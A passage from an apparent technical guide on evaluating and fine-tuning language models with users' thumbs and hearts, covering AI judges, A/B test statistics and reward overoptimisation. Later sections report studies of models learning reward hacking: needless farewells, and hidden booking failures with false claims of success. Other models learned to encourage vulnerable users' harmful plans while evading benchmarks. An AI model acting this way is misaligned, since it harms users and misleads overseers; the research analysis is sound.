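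But on the real data, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback, by 55% to 32% for Gemini and 52% to 35% for Qwen, and the rest were ties. The most informative cases are those where the grader judged that only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Data | Model revising the answers | Cases | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the other answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
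| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real feedback | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

When the only change to an answer was a planted error of this kind, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. But the revisions differed in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the improved style outweighed the errors in the judge's decisions.

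They also suspect that a model is a poor judge of problems it can't solve. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini chose the fixed answer 88% of the time on prompts where it could fix the error itself without feedback, but only 72% of the time where it had needed feedback. The second group of prompts may simply be harder, but the gap suggests that AI judges are least reliable where users know something the judge doesn't, which is where user labels should be most valuable.

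#### How strong the reply is

The weak point is the grader, another AI, which determines which answer was fixed and therefore whether the judge chose wrongly. The researchers checked the grader against human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 on planted errors and 0.24 on real feedback.

Grading errors matter more than usual here, because the grader must be right about both revisions to identify a decisive case reliably. Suppose that revisions fix the problem 90% of the time with feedback and 80% of the time without it, and that the grader has an independent 80% chance of being right about each revision. Kappa would be about 0.43, well above the measured value, but only 49% of the cases that the grader called decisive would really be decisive. In the rest, the judge might have had good reason to choose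 the other answer.

The measured kappa is uncertain because it rests on only 63 answers. Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement if most answers get the same verdict. The researchers describe the grader as only an approximation on real data. They didn't have people check the judge's choices, because people found the long, technical answers too hard to compare. The figures of 34% and 54% therefore show that two AI verdicts often conflict, but not which one is wrong.

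The planted errors are better evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong and the grader agreed with people. The judge still failed to choose the fixed answer in 45% of Gemini's decisive cases, which shows that an AI judge can miss real corrections. But the errors were artificial and the feedback explained how to fix them, so the size of the effect may differ for real users.

The reply also addresses only part of the original study. Besides training models, Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's answers written with and without the user's criticism. On LMSYS, the answers that used the criticism won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the prompt, and 48% when it was also given the criticism. Hiding the criticism therefore explains much of the poor result, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would expect, but even when it was revealed, the two kinds of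 answers were only about equal. The WildBench scores came from a judge that scored each answer separately, so a bias in direct comparisons can't explain them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only had models revise answers on the spot, and they expect the same pattern after training but did not test it.

### Pass/fail grading against stated criteria

A developer can grade each answer as a pass or a fail instead of comparing it with another answer. Suppose a user asks for a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database. The criterion could be "the command deletes only inactive accounts". An answer whose command deletes every account would fail, though it might win a direct comparison if its explanation were clear.

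Don-Yehiya and colleagues used such a test. Their grader is instructed to check whether the revision makes the change requested in the feedback, whether that change is complete, and whether the revision introduces new errors. The grader then gives a score from 1 to 5 and a separate yes or no.

To test a fine-tuned model, the developer would draw a random sample of real prompts and write the criteria before seeing any answers. The reference model and the fine-tuned model would both answer every prompt, and the grader would assess one answer at a time without information about which model wrote it. With 500 prompts, the results might be:

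| | Fine-tuned model passes | Fine-tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model passes | 270 | 30 |
| Reference model fails | 70 | 130 |

The pass rate has risen from 60% to 68%. The table also shows 30 prompts where a good answer became a bad one, and 130 where both models fail. A win rate would count those 130 prompts as ordinary wins and losses.

#### Checking the grader

The grader makes mistakes too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that AI judges wrongly pass some answers and wrongly fail others, and that most evaluations either treat their verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb. It proposes building the error rates into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is a standard one. Let $a$ be the share of good answers that the grader passes and $b$ the share of bad answers that it passes. If the grader passes a share $g$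 of all answers, the true share of good answers is

$$p = \frac{g - b}{a - b}$$

If the grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the reference model's measured pass rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 50% good answers, and the fine-tuned model's 68% corresponds to about 63%. The true improvement is therefore about 13 percentage points, compared with a measured improvement of 8.

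This changes if fine-tuning has made the model's bad answers more convincing. If the grader now passes 50% of them, the fine-tuned model's true rate is 45%, worse than before training. The developer therefore has to measure the grader's error rates separately for each model.

That requires people to label a random sample of both models' answers without knowing the grader's verdicts. If they label 200 answers from one model and judge 100 of them bad, the estimate of how often the grader passes bad answers has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The sample also has to come from real use. The grader in the feedback study matched people's labels well on planted errors and poorly on real conversations, so a good result on artificial tests would have been misleading.

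Expert labels and criteria written in advance can both miss what only the user knows. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A pass/fail grader would have passed the original recipe, but the user might still have given it a thumbs down. The researchers excluded feedback like the vegan request because it wouldn't improve the answer for everyone. Their AI filter classified 52% of the real feedback as this kind or otherwise not useful to other users.

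## Live tests of the label rate

The most direct way to find out whether users approve of a fine-tuned model more often is to let some of them use it and count their labels. In a randomised live test, or A/B test, the developer assigns each user at random to a group, called an arm. One arm gets the current model and another gets the fine-tuned one over the same days. The developer then compares the arms' label rates, the share of answers in each arm that receive a given label.

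Random assignment gives both arms users with similar thresholds and voting habits. If the company redesigns the thumbs-up button during the test, the change affects both arms. Users also label the fine-tuned model's own answers, so the developer doesn't have to reweight old logs.

But the model itself can change how readily users vote. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy users, and users leave a heart on 0.125% of those, for an overall heart rate of 0.1%. If the heart rate then rises by 28%, satisfied users must have become more inclined to leave a heart, because greater satisfaction alone would require 102% of answers to satisfy users.

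The label rate also depends on everything else that differs between the arms. In a 2026 live test at Cursor, which makes a code editor, a newly trained model drew 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, but it also responded 10.3% faster, and some users may simply have liked the speed. The interface can matter even more. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes live tests of a tool that suggests edits while a programmer types. In one test, both arms used the same model, but one arm's editor no longer showed ignored suggestions a second time in another form. That change alone cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22%.

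### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues followed one binary label for Meta's AI chatbot from its selection to a live test. They wanted a label that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to users' long-term satisfaction. They chose hearts, which are rare, but the chatbot has enough traffic that they could still collect 100,000 for training. They acknowledge that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", and that they check the choice later by examining the models it produces.

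To test the link with long-term satisfaction, they measured retention, defined as whether a new user was active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They used a regression to relate retention to the feedback each user gave on the first day, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts the user wrote and images they requested.

| First-day feedback | Odds ratio for retention, per 10 percentage points |
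|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means that users whose heart rate was 10 points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. If half of the other users returned, about 52% of these users would.

The figures are observational, so they don't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users. People who are cheerful or want companionship may leave more hearts and also come back more often, whichever model they use. Adjusting for the number of prompts would not remove these differences between users.

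The ten-percentage-point step is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Even if hearts caused retention at the rate in the table, raising them from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

### A forecast for ten models

The label predictor that Han and colleagues trained on hearts had an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 held-out conversations, all later than the last training example. This test is realistic because a predictor in use always scores conversations newer than its training data. However, a predictor can achieve a high AUROC largely by identifying the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts.

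A second check ruled out that shortcut. The researchers had ten successive versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predictor's scores for each version. They compared these averages with the changes in heart rate measured in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. A predictor that used only the prompt would have given all ten versions the same average.

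With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't show that the forecasts were the right size, because doubling every predicted change would leave the correlation the same. The result supports using the predictor to judge which models will get more hearts, but not to forecast how many more.

None of the ten models had been trained on the predictor's scores, so they had no particular tendency to exploit its errors. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor to block the release of models that would get fewer hearts, but only alongside separate checks of qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They found that the predictor mainly detected a positive tone and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. They also report similar correlations for several other user signals, but warn that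 slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's answers.

### The three-arm test

The researchers then ran a live test of the three versions of their language model, which differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each arm covered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
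| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predictor score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predictor, helpfulness, safety and refusal figures come from fixed sets of prompts rather than the live test. The safety prompts were deliberately provocative, so the violation rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The violation rate rose by about 1.3 percentage points with either weight on hearts.

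Han and colleagues report that helpfulness dropped by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. The score gaps are easier to interpret when the Bradley-Terry model is used to convert them into preference probabilities. If the baseline's answer scores 0.25 higher than the aggressive model's, an annotator has an expected 56% chance of preferring it. For the moderate model, the gap of 0.07 corresponds to 52%.

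The most visible change was in tone. The models trained for hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their answers were about as long as the baseline's, so length doesn't explain the extra hearts.

### Where the farewells came from

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, when the chatbot is probably saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The predictor learned this association, and fine-tuning then made farewells more common, including in conversations that weren't over.

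In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive model said goodbye every time. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. They saw no clear sign of it in the moderate model, but in one of their comparisons with the baseline, that model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both models trained for hearts ended messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

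Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in thumbs up on Meta's chat characters. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to vote on the chatbot's final answer rather than on its clarifying questions. Predictors trained on these votes therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

The word "bye" can explain only a little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages containing it kept their doubled heart rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or farewells worded differently.

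### How many prompts a rare label needs

In an arm with a million prompts, a heart rate of 0.1% gives about 1,000 hearts. The moderate model's 9.7% increase therefore amounts to 97 extra hearts. To decide whether a difference of this kind could be chance, Han and colleagues used a standard test for two proportions. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two heart rates and each arm has $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

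$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Relative to the baseline, it runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate model and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models had the same heart rate. It is 0.034 for the moderate model and far below 0.001 for the aggressive one.

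A developer can use the same quantities to plan a test. Its power is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

prompts, where 0.84 is the term for 80% power. The table applies this formula to the heart rate and to two thumbs-up rates, one similar to the voting rate in Google's coding assistant and one equal to BlenderBot's thumbs-up rate.

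| Label rate before the change | To detect a 5% rise | To detect a 10% rise | To detect a 28% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.4 million | 1.6 million | 230,000 |
| 0.6% | 1.1 million | 270,000 | 38,000 |
| 2.6% | 240,000 | 62,000 | 8,500 |

With a million prompts per arm, a test would detect a true 10% rise in hearts only about 59% of the time. An observed rise would have to be at least 9% to be significant, so if the true rise were 5%, any test that found a significant increase would overstate it by a factor of about 1.8 or more. Developers who test many models and report only the significant gains will tend to overstate them.

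### Repeated prompts from the same users

These calculations treat every prompt as independent. But Meta randomised users, and one user can write many prompts. Some people leave hearts often and most never do, so ten prompts from one person provide less information than one prompt from each of ten people.

The design effect measures this loss. If each user writes $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels on two of a user's prompts, then

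$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose each user writes ten prompts and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.05. If a user left a heart on one message, the chance of a heart on any other of their messages would be about 5%, instead of the usual 0.1%. The design effect is then 1.45, so a million prompts estimate the label rate about as precisely as 690,000 independent ones.

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.45, or about 1.2. For the moderate model, the p-value rises from 0.034 to about 0.08, and the confidence interval becomes −1% to 21%. The aggressive model's gain is still significant, with an interval of 17% to 39%. Each arm would now need 2.4 million prompts to detect a 10% rise with 80% power.

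The true design effect may differ from this hypothetical figure, but anything above about 1.17 would make the moderate result non-significant. With ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of 0.02 would be enough. The researchers also compared two models with the baseline, and a simple correction for this halves the significance threshold to 0.025. The moderate result misses that threshold even if all prompts are independent. However, the moderate model's heart rate was between those of the other two, as expected if the weight on hearts had a real effect.

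The usual solution is to calculate one figure per user and compare the averages across users. Gong and colleagues did this for nearly all of their measures at GitHub. When counting the accepted characters that stayed in the code, they also capped each user's total at 35,000 so that a few very active programmers couldn't dominate the result. They also confirmed that each arm had received its intended share of users. An unexpected imbalance can mean the software failed to assign or record some users correctly.

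### Predicted and observed gains

The three-arm test also shows how accurate the predictor is on models trained to score well on it. The predictor's average score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one, while the rate of hearts in live use rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both forecasts were too high, as one would expect if the models had learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

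But both forecasts lie within the confidence intervals of the live results, even without widening the intervals to account for repeated prompts, so the test can't show that the predictor's forecasts were too optimistic. The gap was also no larger for the aggressive model, which had trained harder on the predictor's scores. Narrowing the margin of error from about 9 percentage points to 2 would require some 22 million independent prompts per arm.

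The comparison is also rough because the researchers had added extra hearts to the training data, which made the baseline's average score of 0.0221 about 22 times the real heart rate. Correcting for this shrinks low scores more than high ones, so the corrected averages might not have risen by exactly 18% and 33%.

### Offline scores in later live tests

Later work at Meta shows that a predictor can be reliable for some models and badly wrong for others. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied a predictor of whether a user of an AI assistant would return for a new session within six hours. They scored each model's answers to 4,832 fixed examples and compared the scores with changes in engagement over seven days of live testing.

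They also built a composite forecast from the predictor's score and three other features. One of the three was whether the new model's capability tier was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the model it was compared with. They fitted the composite to past tests, then applied it unchanged to eight later tests, which contained 113 comparisons between models. The table shows how each method's confident forecasts turned out.

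| Models compared | Method | Confident forecasts | Right direction | Wrong direction | Live result inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier | Predictor alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same tier | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |
| Different tiers | Predictor alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Different tiers | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Among models in the same tier, the predictor never predicted the wrong direction, and the composite was not detectably better. Between tiers, the predictor was almost always wrong, and the composite corrected it mainly by accounting for tier. A fine-tuned model and its reference model would normally be in the same tier, which is the easier case. However, a developer couldn't assume that a predictor tested on small updates would also work for a move to a much larger model.

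All the forecasts predate the live tests, but Li and colleagues decided to separate the results by tier after they knew the outcomes. The 113 comparisons also come from only eight tests and often share a control group, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent results would.

A model that has trained on an offline score is harder to evaluate. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day live tests on eight successive models for Meta's chat characters, and all but version 12 increased engagement. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the average share of days on which people used the product hardly changed.

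The team concluded that training had led the model to produce outputs that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The 65% limit is based largely on one failure, but the gap was visible before users saw the model.

General benchmarks may be less useful than a predictor trained on the label. Gong and colleagues compared offline benchmark scores with live results for 20 candidate models, in two groups. None of the correlations they highlight was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The most promising benchmark used an AI judge to predict whether programmers would accept or reject each suggestion. In both groups, models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals. Each calculation included at most ten models, so quite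 strong relationships could have gone undetected.

### Rates and counts

A label rate is the number of labels divided by the number of answers, so it can rise when there are fewer answers. Suppose users usually leave hearts at the end of a conversation. If a new model makes conversations 22% shorter and users leave the same number of hearts per conversation, the heart rate rises by 28%. The two models that Meta trained for hearts asked fewer follow-up questions and said goodbye more often, so shorter conversations could have contributed to their gains. This effect would not have raised the number of hearts per user.

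Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that a new code-suggestion model had a 28% higher acceptance rate but made 21% fewer suggestions. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the acceptance rate alone could give an exaggerated impression of how much more often the model was useful. The change may still be a real improvement, since programmers got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions.

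Counts per user can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that makes more suggestions may collect more acceptances and more dismissals, so a developer needs the number of answers, the number of positive and negative labels per user, and the rate.

### Results by type of conversation

The mix of conversations can also change. Suppose users leave hearts on 0.3% of messages in companionship chats and 0.05% of messages in factual ones. If companionship chats make up 20% of messages, the overall heart rate is 0.1%. If a warmer model attracts more of these chats and their share rises to 30%, the overall rate increases by 25%, to 0.125%, although users are no more likely to leave a heart in either kind of chat.

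Han and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts in their live test by purpose. Among the ten most common purposes, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. This fits the change in tone and suggests that the overall gain is little evidence of how the models handled factual questions.

Results for single categories are much less precise than the overall figure. A category with a tenth of the prompts would have about 100 hearts in the baseline arm, and the margin of error for the relative change would be about 28 percentage points. Early answers also influence later prompts, so conversations of the same type may no longer be comparable between arms. Grouping users by their first prompt in the test avoids this problem, because they wrote that prompt before either model had answered.

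### What to measure beside the label rate

A live test can measure outcomes that users don't report by clicking, such as whether programmers keep the code they accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also targeted the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

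Gong and colleagues show how the two measures can diverge. They tested a single model meant to replace two older ones. The table gives the changes per user with 95% margins of error. The researchers changed only the model in the first test, and in the second they also changed how the editor handled and displayed suggestions.

| Measure | New model only | New model and new editor settings |
|---|---|---|
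| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Accepted characters still there after 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |

In the first test, the number of suggestions that users accepted stayed about the same, but the amount of code they accepted and kept fell by 13%. Shorter suggestions could cause this fall even if users kept the same proportion of the code they accepted, so the result doesn't prove that the suggestions were worse.

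For a chatbot, a developer could measure task completion by asking a random sample of users in each arm whether the answer solved their problem. They could also check automatically whether code ran, or whether a customer contacted support again about the same issue. These measures cover only some conversations, but they can reveal a model that gets approval from users while solving fewer of their problems.

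Return visits are easier to record but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a user may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't, and they warn against treating engagement as a measure of users' welfare. Longer-term retention avoids some of this ambiguity, but it usually changes very little. *SERM* (2026) reports that in a live test of a model that judges the relevance of search results, negative feedback fell by 1.2% and 14-day retention rose by 0.036%, both statistically significant changes. If half of all users normally returned, detecting a relative change in retention this small with 80% power would take about 120 million users per arm, so most developers will never detect such an effect, whether good or bad.

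Some harms also develop too slowly for a short test to detect, or affect qualities that nobody chose to measure. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 even though its A/B tests had looked favourable.

The more outcomes a test measures, the more likely it is that some will appear to improve or worsen by chance. Gong and colleagues reported 12 measures per test and tried 24 candidate models. The final configuration reduced dismissals by 10% with a p-value of 0.045, which is no longer significant after correction for the 12 measures. The team also used the same tests to choose the winning model, and this tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage. A developer can reduce both problems by naming one main outcome in advance and testing the chosen model again on new users.

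The developer can then set a limit on how much each of the other outcomes may worsen, but a non-significant change doesn't show that a model is safe to release. The final Copilot configuration reduced retained characters by 3.3%, with a confidence interval from a 9% loss to a 2% gain. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 5%, the test would have needed more users, because the interval includes larger losses.

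## When the model learns to get approval without being better

A model trained on binary labels is reward hacking when it raises its chance of a thumbs up without improving its answers, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye too often. This doesn't require intent, because training makes any behavior that earned approval more likely, whether it was real help or flattery.

The threshold model can represent this with one more term. Let $s(x,y)$ be an answer's appeal, meaning everything apart from quality that makes a user more likely to approve of it. Then

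$$P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) + s(x,y) - t(x)\big)$$

Training on the labels rewards both quality and appeal.

### Why more optimisation widens the gap

Suppose quality and appeal vary independently among a model's answers to a prompt, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The developer generates several answers and keeps the one most likely to get a thumbs up, a method called best-of-n sampling. On average, quality and appeal then each account for half of the gain in approval.

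| Answers to choose from | Gain in log-odds of approval | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gain in approval overstates the gain in quality by 0.73 with 4 answers and by 2.29 with 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a general version of this result. If quality and the other part of approval are independent and normally distributed, quality's share of the gain in approval equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances.

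Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising, though more slowly than approval. Quality falls only once making responses more appealing starts to make them worse. For example, adding a sentence of praise to a review of someone's essay may leave the review as useful as before, but filling it with praise leaves no room for criticism.

The developer in this example knows every answer's exact chance of approval, so neither a better label predictor nor more labels would close the gap. A real predictor also makes its own errors, which optimisation exploits in the same way, but more labels can reduce these errors.

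### Proxy reward and true reward

Gao and colleagues studied how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the results get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

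They describe the gold score with two formulas, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is not the drift penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at $d = 2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, or a choice among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 would lower the gold score to 1.16, although the chosen answers would score higher on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

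Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Four times as much data helped a good deal, but going over the same data four times didn't help. A penalty for drift did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only had the same effect as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

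#### What later work changed

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the problem also occurs with DPO and two related methods, although these, like KTO, have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of drift penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the models drifted further from the reference model. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data.

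The training log was not useful for predicting the decline, since the accuracy of the implied reward had no visible relationship with the win rate among models of the same size. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse soonest. Correcting the training for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length was not the only thing the models were exploiting. Rafailov and colleagues did not test KTO.

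Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, then

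$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $pM$ is 1,000, the data term is 7.6, so a KL divergence beyond 7.6 adds risk without raising the limit. If $pM$ is a million, the data term is 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore supports about twice the divergence and raises the largest possible gain by 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

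These experiments used comparisons rather than binary labels. A more important difference from user feedback is that the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so the labels had no systematic bias. If users approve of flattery, collecting more of their labels will help a predictor estimate that bias more accurately but won't remove it.

### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

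Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when labels reward bad answers. They ran KTO repeatedly, with each new version of the model collecting its own labels.

In each round, the current model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the users' point of view. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers ran KTO once over these examples and began the next round with the updated model. Any new behaviour that pleased the simulated users could therefore be labelled thumbs up in the next round, whereas a single run on old logs can only reinforce what an earlier model wrote.

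The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The researchers built four settings, with nearly 130,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
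| Action advice | A user is unsure about trying something risky, such as skipping medication | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question hints at their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. One simulated user with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from the pharmacy where she worked and selling it. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Early trials with a method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, so KTO's loss is probably not the cause.

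#### Targeting a small group

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that vulnerable users gave a thumbs up to validation, even of harmful plans, while the others preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries. Notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory feature, described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

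Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating other users much as it had before training. This happens because a model that can tell the groups apart gets the most approval by giving each group the responses that group rewards.

The way the researchers selected examples may have overrepresented the small group of vulnerable users. If every conversation with a vulnerable user had ranked in the top sixteenth, these users would have supplied 32% of the thumbs up. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, an online post about the work, suggests that the number of such examples matters more than their share. A large chatbot could have many vulnerable users even if they were far fewer than 2% of the total.

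The model didn't need an explicit description of the user either. In follow-up tests, half of the users were vulnerable. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, the model learned to use it. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out the user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

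#### Scores on standard tests

Williams and colleagues then ran three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user gives an opinion of the answer. The second checks whether the model's feedback on a piece of writing or a mathematical solution changes when users say that they like the work or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of an unfinished sentence is toxic.

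| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

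The test scores gave some warning about two of the models. The therapy model trained only on vulnerable users and the political model both scored worse on sycophancy in answers and on toxicity. But the booking model's scores did not change even though it had learned to lie, and the action-advice model scored better than the original model on all three tests.

The model trained with publicly available safety examples in every round also scored better than the original on all three tests, and it had the best scores of any model on two of them. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked, but it did little to reduce the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

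#### How an average hides harm to a few

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of users before training. After training, it gives them to 80% of vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, and still to 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is now

$$0.02 \times 80\% + 0.98 \times 1\% = 2.6\%$$

In a random sample of 400 conversations, the developer would expect about 10 harmful replies after training, compared with 4 before. A difference of that size would usually not be statistically significant. In a sample of 100 conversations with vulnerable users, the expected number would rise from 1 to 80.

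A public test is even less likely to detect the change, because its prompts contain no sign that the user is vulnerable. The model would respond to every prompt as it does to an ordinary user's, so the measured rate would stay at 1% however many prompts the test contained.

#### Filtering the training data

The researchers also tried having GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to discourage users from booking instead. For example, when the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model hid the error and suggested that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user would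 eventually discover.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the trained models still behaved harmfully. The researchers suspect the models extrapolated. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently get better labels, a model may learn to be far more indulgent than any example in its training data.

### Simulated users and small models

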